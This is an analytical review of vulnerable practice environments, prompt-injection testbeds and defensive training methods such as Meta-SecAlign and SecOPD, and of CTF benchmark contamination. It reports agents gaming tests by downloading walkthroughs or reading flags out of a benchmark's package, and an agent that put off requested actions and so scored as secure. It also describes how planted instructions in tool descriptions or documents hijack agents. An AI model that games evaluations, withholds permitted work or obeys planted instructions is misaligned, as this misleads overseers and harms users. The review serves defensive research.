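Pentera found traces of earlier intruders, including cryptocurrency-mining software, on around 20% of the 616 copies of DVWA, or roughly 120 machines. Pentera's press release applies the 20% to all the exposed environments, and SiliconANGLE's *Pentera Labs warns vulnerable demo apps are being actively exploited* (2026) repeats this. That would mean about 385 compromised applications. Help Net Security's *Exposed training apps are showing up in active cloud attacks* correctly limits the figure to DVWA. Pentera gives no rate for the other nine applications. It also does not specify how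 many of the 616 copies were on the servers it tested, so the share among the machines it inspected could be higher.

The data are also older than the January 2026 publication date suggests. E.V.Information Security's *When the Lab Door Stays Open* presented the same study in August 2025, with identical counts of applications and servers. It listed 94 sets of credentials instead of 109, and reported intruders in "multiple cases" without giving a percentage. The two reports are therefore one piece of evidence.

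Pentera sells security testing, so it benefits when companies worry about this problem. The report's subtitle mentions "Fortune 500 Cloud Breaches", which overstates the evidence for the companies it names. The researcher got into cloud accounts belonging to Cloudflare, F5 and Palo Alto Networks, but could not confirm that criminals had been in any of them. Palo Alto Networks replied that its account was an isolated training account with no sensitive data.

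The harm here came from careless deployment. Of the 616 DVWA copies, 334 still had their default password, so breaking in took very little skill. The report contains no evidence that the intruders had learned from DVWA or practised on it. Owners could have prevented the break-ins by keeping the application off the public internet, limiting what its cloud account could do and deleting it after the course. These precautions would not have made it less useful to students.

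None of these studies traces a real attack to skills learned on a public range. That is only weak evidence that it doesn't happen, because their methods could not have detected it. Researchers can trace copied code by the pattern it leaves in malware, but an attacker's use of a skill doesn't show where they learned it. Interviews with convicted hackers, or browsing histories from computers seized by police, might show how often attackers trained on public ranges. Even then, researchers would have to work out whether those people would have learned the same things elsewhere.

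## Do insecure agent testbeds make AI agents safer?

Some insecure agent testbeds teach people how attackers manipulate AI agents. Researchers use others to measure how well agents and their defences resist attacks, mostly prompt injection. The research testbeds have helped developers train models that resist most of the attacks in public tests and lose little of their usefulness, although attackers who adapt to a defence can still get through. The teaching testbeds may help too, but none of six documented examples reports measuring what its players learned.

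### Agents that people attack for practice

Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent began as a challenge that the security company WithSecure created for a 2023 capture-the-flag (CTF) contest in London. Players try to make a chatbot that looks up account transactions reveal another customer's transactions, and then a user's password. *Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent*, a 2024 copy of the project's introductory page (README) in the software directory Ecosyste.ms, includes working solutions to both tasks under a spoiler warning.

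Damn Vulnerable MCP Server covers the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside tools and data. Its ten challenges include tools with instructions hidden in their descriptions, tools with more permissions than they need, and tools that change their behaviour after installation. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Damn Vulnerable MCP Server*, the developer built the project with AI coding tools and put solution guides in the same repository.

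Damn Vulnerable AI Agent is the most elaborate of the six, with 19 agents, 12 categories of flaw and 22 challenges, according to Socket's *damn-vulnerable-ai-agent*. One agent, SecureBot, has strong protections for comparison, while LegacyBot has every flaw switched on. The project can run with a simulated language model instead of a real one, which makes practice free and repeatable, but players are then presumably attacking scripted replies.

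AI Goat is an imitation online shop with a chatbot called Cracky. According to AI Goat's *Hands-On AI Security Labs for LLM Red Teaming*, it has more than 50 attack scenarios covering OWASP's ten main risks for applications that use language models. Players can choose between three levels of defence, so they can test whether a successful attack still works once the shop filters the chatbot's input and output. Orca Security's *Open Source Projects by Orca* describes a separate project with the same name that runs on Amazon's cloud.

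Basileak is a language model without tools, so it is not strictly an agent. Its developers fine-tuned an open model, Falcon 7B, to give in to manipulation over six stages. According to OWASP's *Basileak*, the model repeats a fixed refusal up to three times and then complies, which teaches players that a scripted refusal does not stop a persistent attacker.

ProdBot, the coding assistant in season 4 of the Secure Code Game, is open to people with no AI or programming experience. GitHub estimates that its five levels take about two hours. The other projects are mainly for security researchers and developers, though AI Goat is also meant for students.

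| Testbed | Published solutions | Warning to users | Measure of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent | In the README | None in the 2024 README | 349 GitHub stars |
| Damn Vulnerable MCP Server | Guides in the repository | Never build these flaws into real systems | 1,175 GitHub stars |
| Damn Vulnerable AI Agent | A sample attack for each agent's listed flaws | Do not use in production or expose to the internet | 21 downloads a week from one source |
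| AI Goat | None on the website | Run only on your own machine | None given |
| Basileak | Hints after each stage | Do not use with real users or data | None given |
| Secure Code Game, season 4 | Withheld from the announcement | None in the announcement | Over 10,000 players, all seasons |

Pentera found that people had left older practice applications on public servers, so it matters whether agent testbeds warn against doing this. AI Goat's README, reproduced in dr.molodetz.nl's *AIGoat*, tells users to run it only locally. Damn Vulnerable LLM Agent has no such warning, and it needs a key to OpenAI's paid service, so a stranger who found an exposed copy could at least spend the owner's money.

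None of the six projects' public descriptions mentions a canary string. AI Goat generates new flags for every session, which prevents players from reusing each other's flags but not from sharing the method in a write-up.

The usage figures are hard to compare. GitHub stars are bookmarks, so the star counts from SourcePulse's *damn-vulnerable-MCP-server* and *damn-vulnerable-llm-agent* pages include people who never ran the software. The 21 weekly downloads of Damn Vulnerable AI Agent exclude everyone who installed it as a Docker image, the first method in its README. GitHub published the figure of 10,000 players when it launched season 4, so it counts people who played the earlier seasons.

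None of these numbers measures learning. Basileak's developers report a score of 74.5 out of 100, but it measures how reliably people can exploit the model. Damn Vulnerable AI Agent sends its makers anonymous data on which commands users ran and whether they succeeded. That data could show which exercises people finish, but not whether they build safer agents afterwards.

### How researchers score an agent

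Research testbeds have no hints or lessons, and a program usually scores the results. Many researchers use AgentDojo, which Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024. According to *Render Before Reading* (2026), it simulates a bank, an office workspace, a travel service and the messaging program Slack. The full test has 949 cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal.

In one task, which Chen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025), in *Meta-SecAlign*, reproduce, the user asks the agent to read a notice from the landlord and adjust the rent payment. Suppose an attacker has added a request to the notice for a transfer to another account. When the agent has finished, one check establishes whether the rent payment is now correct, and another establishes whether the attacker's transfer went through. Over many cases, this produces two percentages:

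- utility = user tasks completed ÷ user tasks attempted
- attack success rate = attacker's goals achieved ÷ attacks attempted

The two scores are independent, because an agent can pay the rent correctly and also send the attacker money. Researchers usually also measure utility without attacks, to see how much a defence reduces it in ordinary use.

An agent that does nothing gets a perfect security score, and *Render Before Reading* describes a mild case of this. Claude Haiku 4.5 had an attack success rate of zero under AgentDojo's default instructions, but the records showed that it often put off financial actions when the request left out details. To reduce the effect of inaction on the security score, the researchers then told the agent that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification.

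Attacks can also do damage without achieving their goal. *INFUSE* (2026), a newer test of prompt injection, found that attackers succeeded in only 8.4% of runs with the same model, but its utility, the share of tasks it completed, fell from 75.0% to 52.6% when attacks were present. The average attack success rate across the models tested was 19.6%.

That figure comes from a language model that judged each run. A simpler automatic check gave an average of 15.4%. The gap in usefulness scores was much larger. For GPT-4o-mini without attacks, the judge accepted 77.5% of the results, while executable tests accepted 37.5%. Papers also define a successful attack differently. AgentDojo's own check requires the agent to carry out the attacker's action with the right details, but *SecOPD* (Peng, Lian and colleagues, 2026) counts an attack as successful once the agent calls the malicious tool. Comparisons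 within one paper are therefore much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

### Training models to ignore planted instructions

Developers can put filters around an agent, restrict what it may do, or train the model itself to treat outside text purely as information. Chen and colleagues trained the model, starting from an existing method called SecAlign.

For each training example, the researchers took an ordinary question with accompanying text and inserted an unrelated question into the text. For example, a user might ask for a recipe, while the text contains the name of a dish and a question about the history of yoga. The preferred answer gives the recipe, and the rejected answer discusses yoga. Direct preference optimisation then trains the model to raise the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one.

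SecAlign always put the planted instruction at the end of the text, so the model learned to ignore whatever instruction came last. In AgentDojo, the last instruction is often the user's own request, so the model ignored it and produced nothing. The large version of SecAlign had an attack success rate of 0% on AgentDojo but completed only 6.2% of the user tasks, compared with 59.8% for the same model without any defence.

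For their new method, Meta-SecAlign, Chen and colleagues put about half of the planted questions at the start instead. They also used the model's own earlier answers as training examples, so the model did not have to imitate another model's style. On Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, attack success on AgentDojo fell from 14.7% to 1.9%. Across eight tests of usefulness, the largest drop was 2.7 percentage points, on web navigation.

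None of the test attacks appeared in the training data, which contained general questions and no agent tasks. The model seems to have gained a fairly broad ability to separate instructions from information. When asked to rephrase commands without carrying them out, it succeeded 78.9% of the time, up from 19.8% before training.

The Llama model's utility on AgentDojo rose from 59.8% to 84.5% after training. The original model had often failed to call tools properly or got stuck in a loop, and training removed these faults for reasons the researchers could not establish. With three other models, utility fell by one to two points. The defence therefore seems to reduce utility only slightly on fixed tests, but developers should not expect it to improve their agents.

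Peng and colleagues tried to give the model more detailed feedback. A manipulated agent often answers the user's question correctly and then obeys the planted instruction as well, so a single mark for the whole response penalises the good part along with the bad. SecOPD marks each token separately. The model in training writes a response to text with a planted instruction, and a frozen copy of the original model, which sees the same text without the instruction, rates every token of that response:

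feedback = log *p*(token | clean text) − log *p*(token | text with planted instruction)

The frozen copy supplies the first probability and the model in training supplies the second. Both probabilities also depend on the tokens already written. In one example, the user wanted an explanation of biodiversity, and the planted instruction asked for an additional sentence about winter. A model that has seen only the clean text is unlikely to mention winter, so those tokens get negative feedback. The explanation of biodiversity is about as likely with or without the planted instruction, so training changes it little.

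The researchers tested the method on the open-weight model Qwen3.6-27B. For comparison, they trained the same model with Meta-SecAlign and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores the whole response. In the last column of the table, the attacker adapts to each defence. Those attacks come from SEP, a test in which the model processes a document without using tools.

| Training | Attack success, AgentDojo | Utility, AgentDojo | Attack success, adaptive attacker on SEP |
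|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 92.8% | 97.9% |
| Meta-SecAlign | 5.5% | 92.8% | 94.0% |
| GRPO | 0.7% | 82.5% | 61.2% |
| SecOPD | 4.7% | 90.7% | 9.0% |

SecOPD and Meta-SecAlign are practically tied on AgentDojo, only 0.8 points apart. The two papers differ by more than that on Meta-SecAlign alone. Peng and colleagues report 5.5% and Chen and colleagues report 2.2% on the same Qwen model, although the papers share two authors. They may have set up the model differently, since Chen and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning.

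SecOPD had some odd side effects of a kind that an average score can hide. The trained model's overall score on one mathematics test rose slightly, but it failed 46 problems that the original model had solved. In 20 of these, it switched to an unrelated problem or garbled its final answer. It made a mistake in mathematical reasoning in only four.

OpenAI has taken a broader approach, ranking instructions by their source. The system's operator ranks highest, followed by the application's developer, the user and, last, text from tools. The model should follow a lower-ranking instruction only if it can do so without breaking a higher-ranking one. Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) trained this behaviour in *IH-Challenge* using simple tasks that a program can mark, such as keeping a number secret or answering in a particular format. Another language model wrote messages designed to make the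 model break the task's rule.

This training raised the average robustness of GPT-5-Mini from 84.1% to 94.1% across 16 tests. Its robustness against human red-teamers who adapted their attacks rose from 63.8% to 88.2%. The trained model also reached the top of OpenAI's internal test of prompt injection against agents, which uses fixed attacks.

The model could have scored well by refusing anything that mentioned a password, so Guo and colleagues included harmless tasks where a refusal counted as a failure. Its performance on science and mathematics hardly changed. In ordinary conversations, however, its win rate against an older OpenAI model, o1, fell from 71% to 66%, and a measure of whether users liked its style fell from 0.46 to 0.40. Those declines are a modest drawback for an agent with access to someone's bank account, but perhaps not for a chatbot that only writes poems.

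*GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger effort at OpenAI, in which an attacking model and several defending models trained together. The attacker earned a reward when a valid attack succeeded, and a defender earned one for resisting the attack and finishing its original task. As each side improved, training became harder for the other. OpenAI has used attacks from this system or its predecessors to train every production model since GPT-5.2.

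The researchers call GPT-5.6 OpenAI's most robust model to prompt injection at that time, but write that robustness "remains far from solved". GPT-Red had found working attacks on every earlier model in the GPT-5 series. Training GPT-Red took computing power on the scale of some of OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning runs, which few other developers could afford.

Public testbeds played only a small part in training. Chen, Peng and their colleagues used general questions, Guo and colleagues wrote artificial conflicts, and OpenAI converted its existing agent tasks into practice environments for GPT-Red. AgentDojo was useful mainly for testing defences. Without it, the original SecAlign might still seem to protect a model with almost no loss of usefulness, as its developers had reported from smaller tests.

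### Why a good score on a public testbed can mislead

A model can pass a security test by learning what the test looks like. SecAlign's shortcut depended on the position of an instruction, but models could also learn to rely on wording, names or settings. In the rent task, for example, the agent's instructions introduce the user as Emma Johnson, an employee of Blue Sparrow Tech. These names are in public material, and Chen and colleagues have added records of their own runs to AgentDojo's repository. A model trained on this material might become suspicious when it saw the company's name, but be less careful at a real company. Researchers could check for this by changing the names and settings while keeping the tasks the same.

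Models can also learn to resist only the attacks they train on. Wallace and colleagues argue that earlier collections of training attacks were too small, so models quickly adapted to their patterns and remained vulnerable to other attacks. But Guo and colleagues found that GPT-5-Mini improved against several types of attack they had kept out of its training. Variety in the training data seems to help, though attacks left out of training can still resemble those included.

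A single test can reveal little about how well a commercial model resists planted instructions. Chen and colleagues measured attack success rates of 0.2% for GPT-5 and 2.3% for Gemini 3 Pro on AgentDojo, but 52.6% and 74.6% on SEP. Some of this difference is harmless, because the requests planted in SEP are harmless, and answering an extra question does far less damage than sending money to a stranger. But neither model can have learned a general rule against following instructions in a document.

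Defences that scored well on fixed tests have generally done much worse against attackers who adapt to them. Peng and colleagues' results also show that a fixed test can rank defences in the wrong order. GRPO looked safest on AgentDojo, with an attack success rate of 0.7%, but the adaptive attacker beat it far more often than it beat SecOPD. Meta-SecAlign looked about as good as SecOPD on AgentDojo but failed almost completely against the adaptive attacker.

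The two tests also differ in that SEP involves documents and the adaptive attacker had ten attempts at each example. Even on SEP, Meta-SecAlign let through 28.9% of fixed attacks, compared with 1.3% for SecOPD. So the change from AgentDojo to SEP probably explains part of the difference and the adaptive attacker explains the rest, and the AgentDojo results alone would not have shown either effect.

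*AutoDojo* (2026), a version of the test that generates new attacks, found a similar problem with a filter called PIGuard. The filter reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's fixed attacks on DeepSeek-v4-Pro to 0.0%, but the new attacks still succeeded in 8.2% of cases, more often than the fixed attacks had with no filter. The filter also reduced the agent's utility in the absence of attacks from 89.5% to 54.4%.

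Attack success also depends on the user's task. *AutoDojo* sorted tasks by how much the user left to the agent's judgement. In the banking setting, attacks on an undefended Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 66.7% of the time when the user left the most open and 13.9% of the time when the user had specified everything. These open tasks resemble the requests that Claude Haiku 4.5 tended to put off. An agent that asks for details is more annoying but may be safer, and a test that counts every question as inaction would not show this.

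Researchers are trying to make the tests harder to learn. *PI-Hunter* (2026) uses AgentDyn, an extension of AgentDojo with more open-ended situations. *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026), a report on a model for personal devices, uses a variant of AgentDojo in which another language model refines its attack up to six times. The variant keeps AgentDojo's 949 combinations, so it varies the attacks more than the tasks. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) ran 13 models on AgentDojo to check whether comparisons between them hold when an attack reaches the agent by another route. This matters to anyone who picks a model by its published score.

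### Measured benefits and untested claims

Vulnerable software also helps people test security scanners. *VIPER-MCP* describes a scanner for the kind of server that Damn Vulnerable MCP Server imitates. In real projects drawn from 39,884 public repositories, the scanner found 67 servers with previously unknown flaws that now have entries in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The researchers added 63 servers whose flaws were already public and used all 130 to compare scanners.

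The scan found the new flaws in real software before the testbed existed, so the testbed contributed only the comparison between scanners. That comparison favours the researchers' own scanner, which had already found more than half of the flaws in the set. The collection described in *VIPER-MCP* (2026) would be a fairer test of somebody else's scanner.

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company runs privately to find flaws in its Atlas browser's agent, so that it can fix them before criminals use them. According to ITPro, OpenAI then trains new versions of the agent on the attacks that currently work. Fortune (2025) quotes the company comparing prompt injection to scams and saying that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'".

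Teaching testbeds can demonstrate that a defence works. Damn Vulnerable AI Agent includes two agents with identical code, one of which has a program that blocks actions outside its permissions. In the standard demonstration, both agents read the same planted instruction and try to send data to an outsider, but only the unprotected one succeeds. Its makers caution that the demonstration shows one blocked action and that the protected agent can still leak information in conversation. They also chose the attack and sell or promote the defence. The README, as reproduced by Socket, has a table that matches each type of attack to one of their own tools.

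Researchers have therefore measured how useful vulnerable agents and tools are for finding flaws, comparing defences and training models. The idea that the teaching testbeds make developers better at security is only a claim. GitHub hopes players of its game will learn to spot weaknesses instinctively when they review an agent's design or decide how much freedom to give it. This is plausible because many developers have never seen an agent follow instructions in a stranger's text, and seeing it once may make them more careful.

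GitHub could also test this fairly easily by inviting a few hundred new players to review the design of an agent with known flaws. A random half would play before the review, and the rest after it. If those who played first found more flaws, or granted the agent fewer unnecessary permissions, the two hours of play would have been worthwhile. A follow-up some months later could show whether the effect lasted.

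Such a trial might find that players become better at attacking agents without becoming much better at building them. Peng and colleagues recommend that developers give an agent only the access it needs, limit and monitor its actions, and filter what it reads, even if its model has had defensive training. A player who gets ProdBot to reveal a file practises none of these measures. AI Goat's adjustable defences and the paired agents in Damn Vulnerable AI Agent come closer to teaching defence, because players can see which protection stopped an attack. Season 3 of GitHub's game went further by asking players to harden the language models they had just broken into.

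## How much of a model's score on public challenges is memory or look-up?

Models have memorised some public flags, but recalled flags seem to explain only a small part of their scores. Looking up answers can matter much more. In one experiment, agents were told to search the web first, and they may have copied the answers to about half of the challenges they solved. Both effects are hard to measure because a correct flag looks the same whether the model worked it out, remembered it or found it on a blog.

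### Asking for the flag without the files

The simplest test for memory is to ask a model for the flag without giving it anything to analyse. *Reveree* gave each model only the written descriptions of 88 reverse-engineering challenges, in which the player must work out what a compiled program does without seeing its source code. Of these, 27 came from picoCTF and 61 from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of older challenges from New York University's competitions. A model that produces the right flag from the description alone has almost certainly seen it before.

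Anthropic's Opus 4.7 gave the exact flag for two of the 27 picoCTF challenges (7.4%). For 25.9%, its answer was a partial match, sharing at least four consecutive characters with the real flag. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the same partial-match rate and Codex had a rate of 18.5%, but neither gave an exact flag. On the NYU challenges, no model gave an exact flag or had a partial-match rate above 3.3%.

The two exact answers are good evidence of memory rather than guessing. CAISI found that agents often tried to guess flags from the wording of challenges in Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from past competitions, but none of the guesses succeeded. The partial matches are weaker evidence, because flags are often short phrases that refer to the puzzle, and a model might get four characters right by guessing a likely word.

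Memorized flags could not have raised Opus 4.7's score by much. It solved 25 of the 27 picoCTF challenges when it had the files. If it had failed the two whose flags it knew, its score would have dropped from 93% to 85%. It also solved 48% of the NYU challenges, though it could not recite any of their flags.

This test probably misses some cases of memory. A model may recognise a challenge only when it sees the program, or it may remember how somebody solved it but not the flag. Records of the agents' work can provide more evidence, but they are easy to misread. In the successful picoCTF runs, agents disassembled or decompiled the program only 6% of the time, compared with 64% for the NYU challenges. This gap may not be a sign of memory, because many of the picoCTF challenges are easy and come with source code, so there is often nothing to disassemble.

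An earlier project, EnIGMA, looked for runs in which the agent submitted a flag in a single step or without any analysis. *Reveree* points out that this check catches only the most blatant recall. An agent that remembers the method will still open the file, run the usual tools and write a program to extract the flag, so its record will look like that of an agent that worked out the method itself.

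### Changing how a challenge looks

Researchers can also change a challenge's appearance while keeping the solution the same. A model that relies on recognising the challenge should then do worse. *Reveree* took the challenges that three models had already solved, renamed them or reworded their descriptions by hand, and ran the agents again.

On picoCTF, success rates fell by at most five percentage points. On the NYU challenges, Opus 4.7 lost 7.7 points after either renaming or rewording. Codex lost 18.8 points after renaming and 12.5 after rewording, while GPT-5 lost 30 and 25 points respectively. *Reveree* concludes that the models rely partly on surface cues but mostly analyse the program.

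Memory does not easily explain these results, because performance fell most on the challenges whose flags the models could not recall. Chance is a plausible explanation. Each model attempted each challenge once, and the researchers retested it only on the ones it had solved, so its starting score was always 100%. A model with an 80% chance of solving each challenge would solve about 80% of them on the retest, so its score would fall by about 20 points even if nothing had changed.

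This effect should be larger on the NYU challenges, which are harder, so success depends more on luck. The samples are also small, and Codex's loss of 18.8 points is three challenges out of 16. Rerunning the unchanged challenges would show how much of the fall was due to chance.

Honarvar, Coppock and colleagues (2026), in *Capture the Flags*, ran a much larger experiment that avoids this problem. They wrote a tool called Evolve-CTF, which rewrites a challenge's Python code without changing its behaviour or its flag. They used it to make 24 versions, including the original, of each of 16 challenges, two from Cybench and 14 from a collection called InterCode. They tested 13 model configurations five times on every version, so each type of change had 1,040 attempts. The comparison is fair because the original versions were run as many times as the altered ones.

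| Version of the challenge | Attempts that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Original | 98.0% |
| Variables, functions and classes renamed | 97.3% |
| Misleading comments added | 97.0% |
| Useless loops, conditions, functions and comments added together | 64.0% |
| Renamed, with all of these additions | 55.7% |
| Processed with a code obfuscator | 28.4% |

Renaming made almost no difference to scores, so the models did not depend on familiar names in the code. Scores fell much more when the obfuscator renamed everything, encrypted the text inside the program and compressed the result.

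The altered challenges take more work than the originals, so the fall from 98.0% to 28.4% is not proof that the models had memorised the originals. When the additions were combined, agents used their tools almost twice as often as on the originals. Of all failures, 97.9% occurred because the agent reached its limit of 200,000 tokens, and only 1.1% because it had submitted three wrong flags. In one failed run on an obfuscated challenge, DeepSeek's model identified the code as compressed and wrote a program to unpack it, but the program contained a syntax error. By the time the model had a working version, it had too few tokens left to finish.

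Results on the obfuscated versions are evidence against widespread flag recall. Obfuscation leaves the flag unchanged, so a model that had memorised it could have submitted it without solving the challenge. Each run allowed three guesses. Three of the 16 challenges require little more than running the supplied file, and nearly all models solved these in every version. Without those three, the success rate on obfuscated code would be roughly 12%. Even if recall explained all of those successes, which is unlikely, models would have recalled the flag in only about one attempt in eight.

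This argument assumes that a model can recognise a challenge from its description when the code is unreadable. The *Reveree* results suggest that Opus 4.7 sometimes can, and the picoCTF challenges in *Reveree* came from the same InterCode collection. But Honarvar and colleagues chose challenges that models could already solve, so we can learn little from their results about whether memory helps with harder ones. A remembered method could also have helped the agent solve the original challenges but not the versions whose code it couldn't read.

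### Comparing old challenges with live ones

*CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026) tested agents in five live online competitions in July and August 2025. Because the challenges had not been published before, the models could not have memorised them. The study used GPT-4.1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, each with two agent programs, EnIGMA and D-CIPHER. Agents had up to three attempts at each challenge and could spend about $3 per attempt.

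On average, the agents solved 6.3% of the live challenges. The same agents solved 14.4% of 180 challenges from NYU CTF Bench, which date from 2017 to 2023. All six combinations of model and agent did at least twice as well on the old challenges. (These models are much weaker than current ones, so the absolute scores are out of date.)

Memory could explain the difference, since people had posted solutions to many of the old challenges before the models' training data ended. The live challenges may also have been harder. The old competitions had an average CTFtime weight of 31.64 and the live ones 39.64. These weights reflect participation, results and player votes. Lee and colleagues describe the two sets as broadly comparable in the main text, but acknowledge in an appendix that the live competitions were harder on average by this measure.

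UIUCTF, with a weight of 69.35, and SekaiCTF, with 55.00, account for the higher live average. The other three live events have weights of about 25, below the average for the old competitions. Five of the six combinations went unranked at SekaiCTF, which apparently means they solved nothing. Comparing the old challenges with only the three easier live events would have reduced the difference in difficulty.

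CTFtime's weights also apply to whole competitions, but these agents solved only a small fraction of the challenges in each, so their scores depended mainly on how many very easy challenges the organisers had included. A famous competition can include a few simple puzzles for beginners that an obscure one lacks. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate difficulty from contamination and call their analysis suggestive.

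The three models ranked in the same order on old and live challenges, with GPT-4.1 first and Claude 3.5 Sonnet last. Old challenges may still be useful for comparing models, even if they exaggerate what each model can do. But with only three models, the rankings could easily have matched by chance. A developer that trained on much more CTF material than its competitors could also still gain an unfair lead.

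### Telling a model not to remember

Lee and colleagues tried to isolate memory by keeping the challenges the same but telling agents to rely on reasoning and not use prior knowledge of the specific task. They used D-CIPHER with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash because Anthropic had withdrawn the Claude model by then. Across the 180 old challenges, the two models' combined successes fell from 49 out of 360 (13.6%) to 35 (9.7%).

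According to Lee and colleagues, this fall suggests that a significant part of the agent's success came from contamination. But a model cannot delete a fact from its weights on request, and it may be unable to trace an idea to a particular write-up. The agent could therefore still have used some memorized material despite the instruction, in which case the fall would understate the effect of contamination.

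The instruction could also have lowered scores for reasons unrelated to memorised answers. A cautious model might avoid a standard technique because it learned it in training, or give up sooner because it is unsure what it may use. The researchers meant to allow general security knowledge, but the added wording did not explicitly permit it. They could have tested for this effect by giving the same instruction on live challenges, where there were no solutions to remember. If scores had fallen there too, the instruction itself would have been partly responsible for the drop.

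The difference may also be partly due to chance. If the instruction had no effect, a difference this large would still occur about one time in ten, by a rough calculation that treats the two sets of runs as independent. A proper test would compare the results challenge by challenge.

The fall from 13.6% to 9.7% also fits poorly with *Reveree*, which used the same benchmark and agent program. If more than a quarter of the successes had come from memorised flags, at least a few models should have been able to recite some flags, but none could. Both results could still be right, because *Reveree* covered only reverse-engineering challenges and tested different models, and because models might remember how to solve a challenge without remembering its flag. Even so, the fall is not a reliable estimate of how much memory contributes.

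### Do published solutions raise scores?

Another approach is to compare challenges that have solutions online with challenges that do not. *AICrypto* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) did this for 150 cryptography challenges, in which the player typically receives a faulty encryption program and must recover a secret message. The competitions' organisers had published official solutions for 85 of them.

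None of the 17 models did better on the challenges with official solutions. Gemini 2.5 Pro solved 47% of those and 68% of the rest, while o3 at its highest reasoning setting solved 47% and 63%. Pooling all the models' results gives 27% for challenges with official solutions and 42% for those without. (The published table gives DeepSeek-V3 the same percentage for both groups, but its counts, 9 out of 85 and 9 out of 65, show a small difference in the same direction.)

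The 15-point gap is too large to safely support Wang and colleagues' conclusion that contamination has not meaningfully inflated the scores. Having a solution online should not make a challenge harder for a model, so the two groups must differ in some other way. Most likely, the challenges with official solutions were harder to begin with. If so, memory could have raised the models' scores on them from an even lower level, and this comparison would not show it.

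Players also post their own write-ups, so some of the 65 challenges without an official solution probably had an unofficial one. The comparison therefore tests only whether official solutions give models an extra advantage. Of the 150 challenges, 137 date from 2023 or later, so models had less time to encounter solutions in training. *AICrypto* also removed the original descriptions, which left models with fewer clues for recognising a challenge.

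A stronger test would give the same challenges to several generations of models. If newer models improved more on challenges whose solutions had appeared in the meantime than on equally difficult challenges without published solutions, memory would be a likely cause. Researchers can no longer run this test cleanly on *AICrypto*, because Wang and colleagues have published their own solutions to all 150 challenges.

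*PentestEval* (Yang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared models' performance on security flaws disclosed before and after their training data ended. Models could have read about only the earlier flaws in training. The researchers built 12 vulnerable systems based on real incidents and divided penetration testing into stages, such as finding weaknesses, choosing which to attack and writing a working attack. Across the stages, models had no consistent advantage on the earlier flaws.

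This is reassuring about the benchmark, but it is a weak test of memory. When a task required details of a flaw, the researchers gave every model those details, so remembering them would not have helped much. The models could also search the web when looking for weaknesses. A test without supplied details or web access would show more clearly whether the models knew the older flaws better.

One of the systems contained an undisclosed flaw, and none of the models identified it. Yang and colleagues attribute this to the lack of any public record for the models to find. One flaw is too little evidence to measure how much models depend on published information, but it does show why results on known flaws may not carry over to unknown ones.

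Together, these studies make it unlikely that memorised flags account for most of a typical score. They provide much less evidence about remembered methods, because renaming a challenge does not change its underlying idea. A model that has read ten explanations of the same cryptographic mistake may recognise it in a new program. Whether that counts as contamination or ordinary learning depends on how closely the new program resembles the ones in those explanations.

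### Agents that find the answer online

Look-up is easier to study than memory because the agent's log records which page it opened, what text came back and what it submitted next.

CAISI used a language model to search its old test logs for cases where agents looked up solutions, and people then checked the successful ones. On Cybench, agents had used their programming tools to download walkthroughs of the competitions, and sometimes searched the pages for text in the format of a flag. According to Hamin and Edelman, agents obtained a solution by looking it up in 0.3% of the Cybench logs.

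CAISI found three such cases for GPT-5 and one for o3, also from OpenAI. It found none for the other models it checked, which included GPT-4o and several versions of Claude and DeepSeek. More capable agents may be better at finding solutions, or more likely to look for them, but four cases are too few to tell.

Hamin and Edelman describe 0.3% as a lower bound. The human reviewers could reject the language model's false alarms, but they would not see any cases it missed. The figure also counts only look-ups that produced a successful solution. Across its tests, CAISI found that attempts to solve tasks in unintended ways were much more common than successes.

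Lee and colleagues found far more look-up after they added a web search tool to D-CIPHER. Its success rate on the old NYU challenges rose from 12.59% to 24.07%, or from 68 to 130 successes out of 540 (three models with 180 challenges each). The researchers found 71 cases of look-up in the logs. The agent copied a flag directly in 63 of these and used a write-up to solve the challenge in the other eight.

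If all 71 cases ended in success, look-up accounts for 55% of the successes, and the agents solved only 59 challenges without it. That is nine fewer than the version that could not search, so the search tool may not have improved their problem-solving at all. However, the researchers call the 71 cases "attempts", and some may have failed. The agents might also have solved some of those challenges if they had not found the answer first.

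In one case, an agent found the benchmark's documentation, installed its public software package and read the flag from the data inside. The benchmark's creators had included the flags for every challenge in that package, so an agent could look up the answers even if no player had published a write-up.

Some searches were research rather than look-up. In the challenge "target_practice", the agent searched for common types of CTF challenge and ways to approach them. It read general tutorials, then examined the program and worked out the solution. D-CIPHER without the search tool also solved it. Human players would be allowed to read such tutorials during a competition, so a test that cut off all web access would also prevent legitimate research.

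The experiment made look-up more likely than many other tests do. The agents' instructions required them to begin with a web search, and an example plan suggested researching both techniques and solutions. Lee and colleagues defend the requirement by pointing out that human players also start by searching. But during a live competition nobody has posted write-ups of its challenges yet, whereas an agent searching years later may find them.

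The AI security company Dreadnode examined 1,518 runs by 22 models. The models passed 41.5% of the runs but solved only 26.1% cleanly, so about 37% of the passes (roughly 234 of 630) were not clean. Look-up accounts for at most that share, since a pass can fail to be clean for other reasons.

### Why the look-up rates differ so much

CAISI's 0.3% and Dreadnode's 37% differ partly because they have different denominators. CAISI divided the number of successful look-ups by all its logs, including those in which the agent failed, whereas the 37% is a share of passes only. The table compares the results. For Lee and colleagues, it counts each model's result on each challenge as one run.

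| Audit | What it counted | Share of all runs | Share of passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI, Cybench | Solutions obtained through look-up | At least 0.3% | Not given |
| Lee and colleagues, with web search | Look-up cases in the logs | Up to 13% | Up to 55% |
| Dreadnode | Passes that were not clean | Up to 15.4% | Up to 37% |

The denominator cannot explain the whole gap between CAISI's result and the other two. Even if only one in ten of CAISI's logs had ended in success, look-up would account for about 3% of those successes, still far below the other results.

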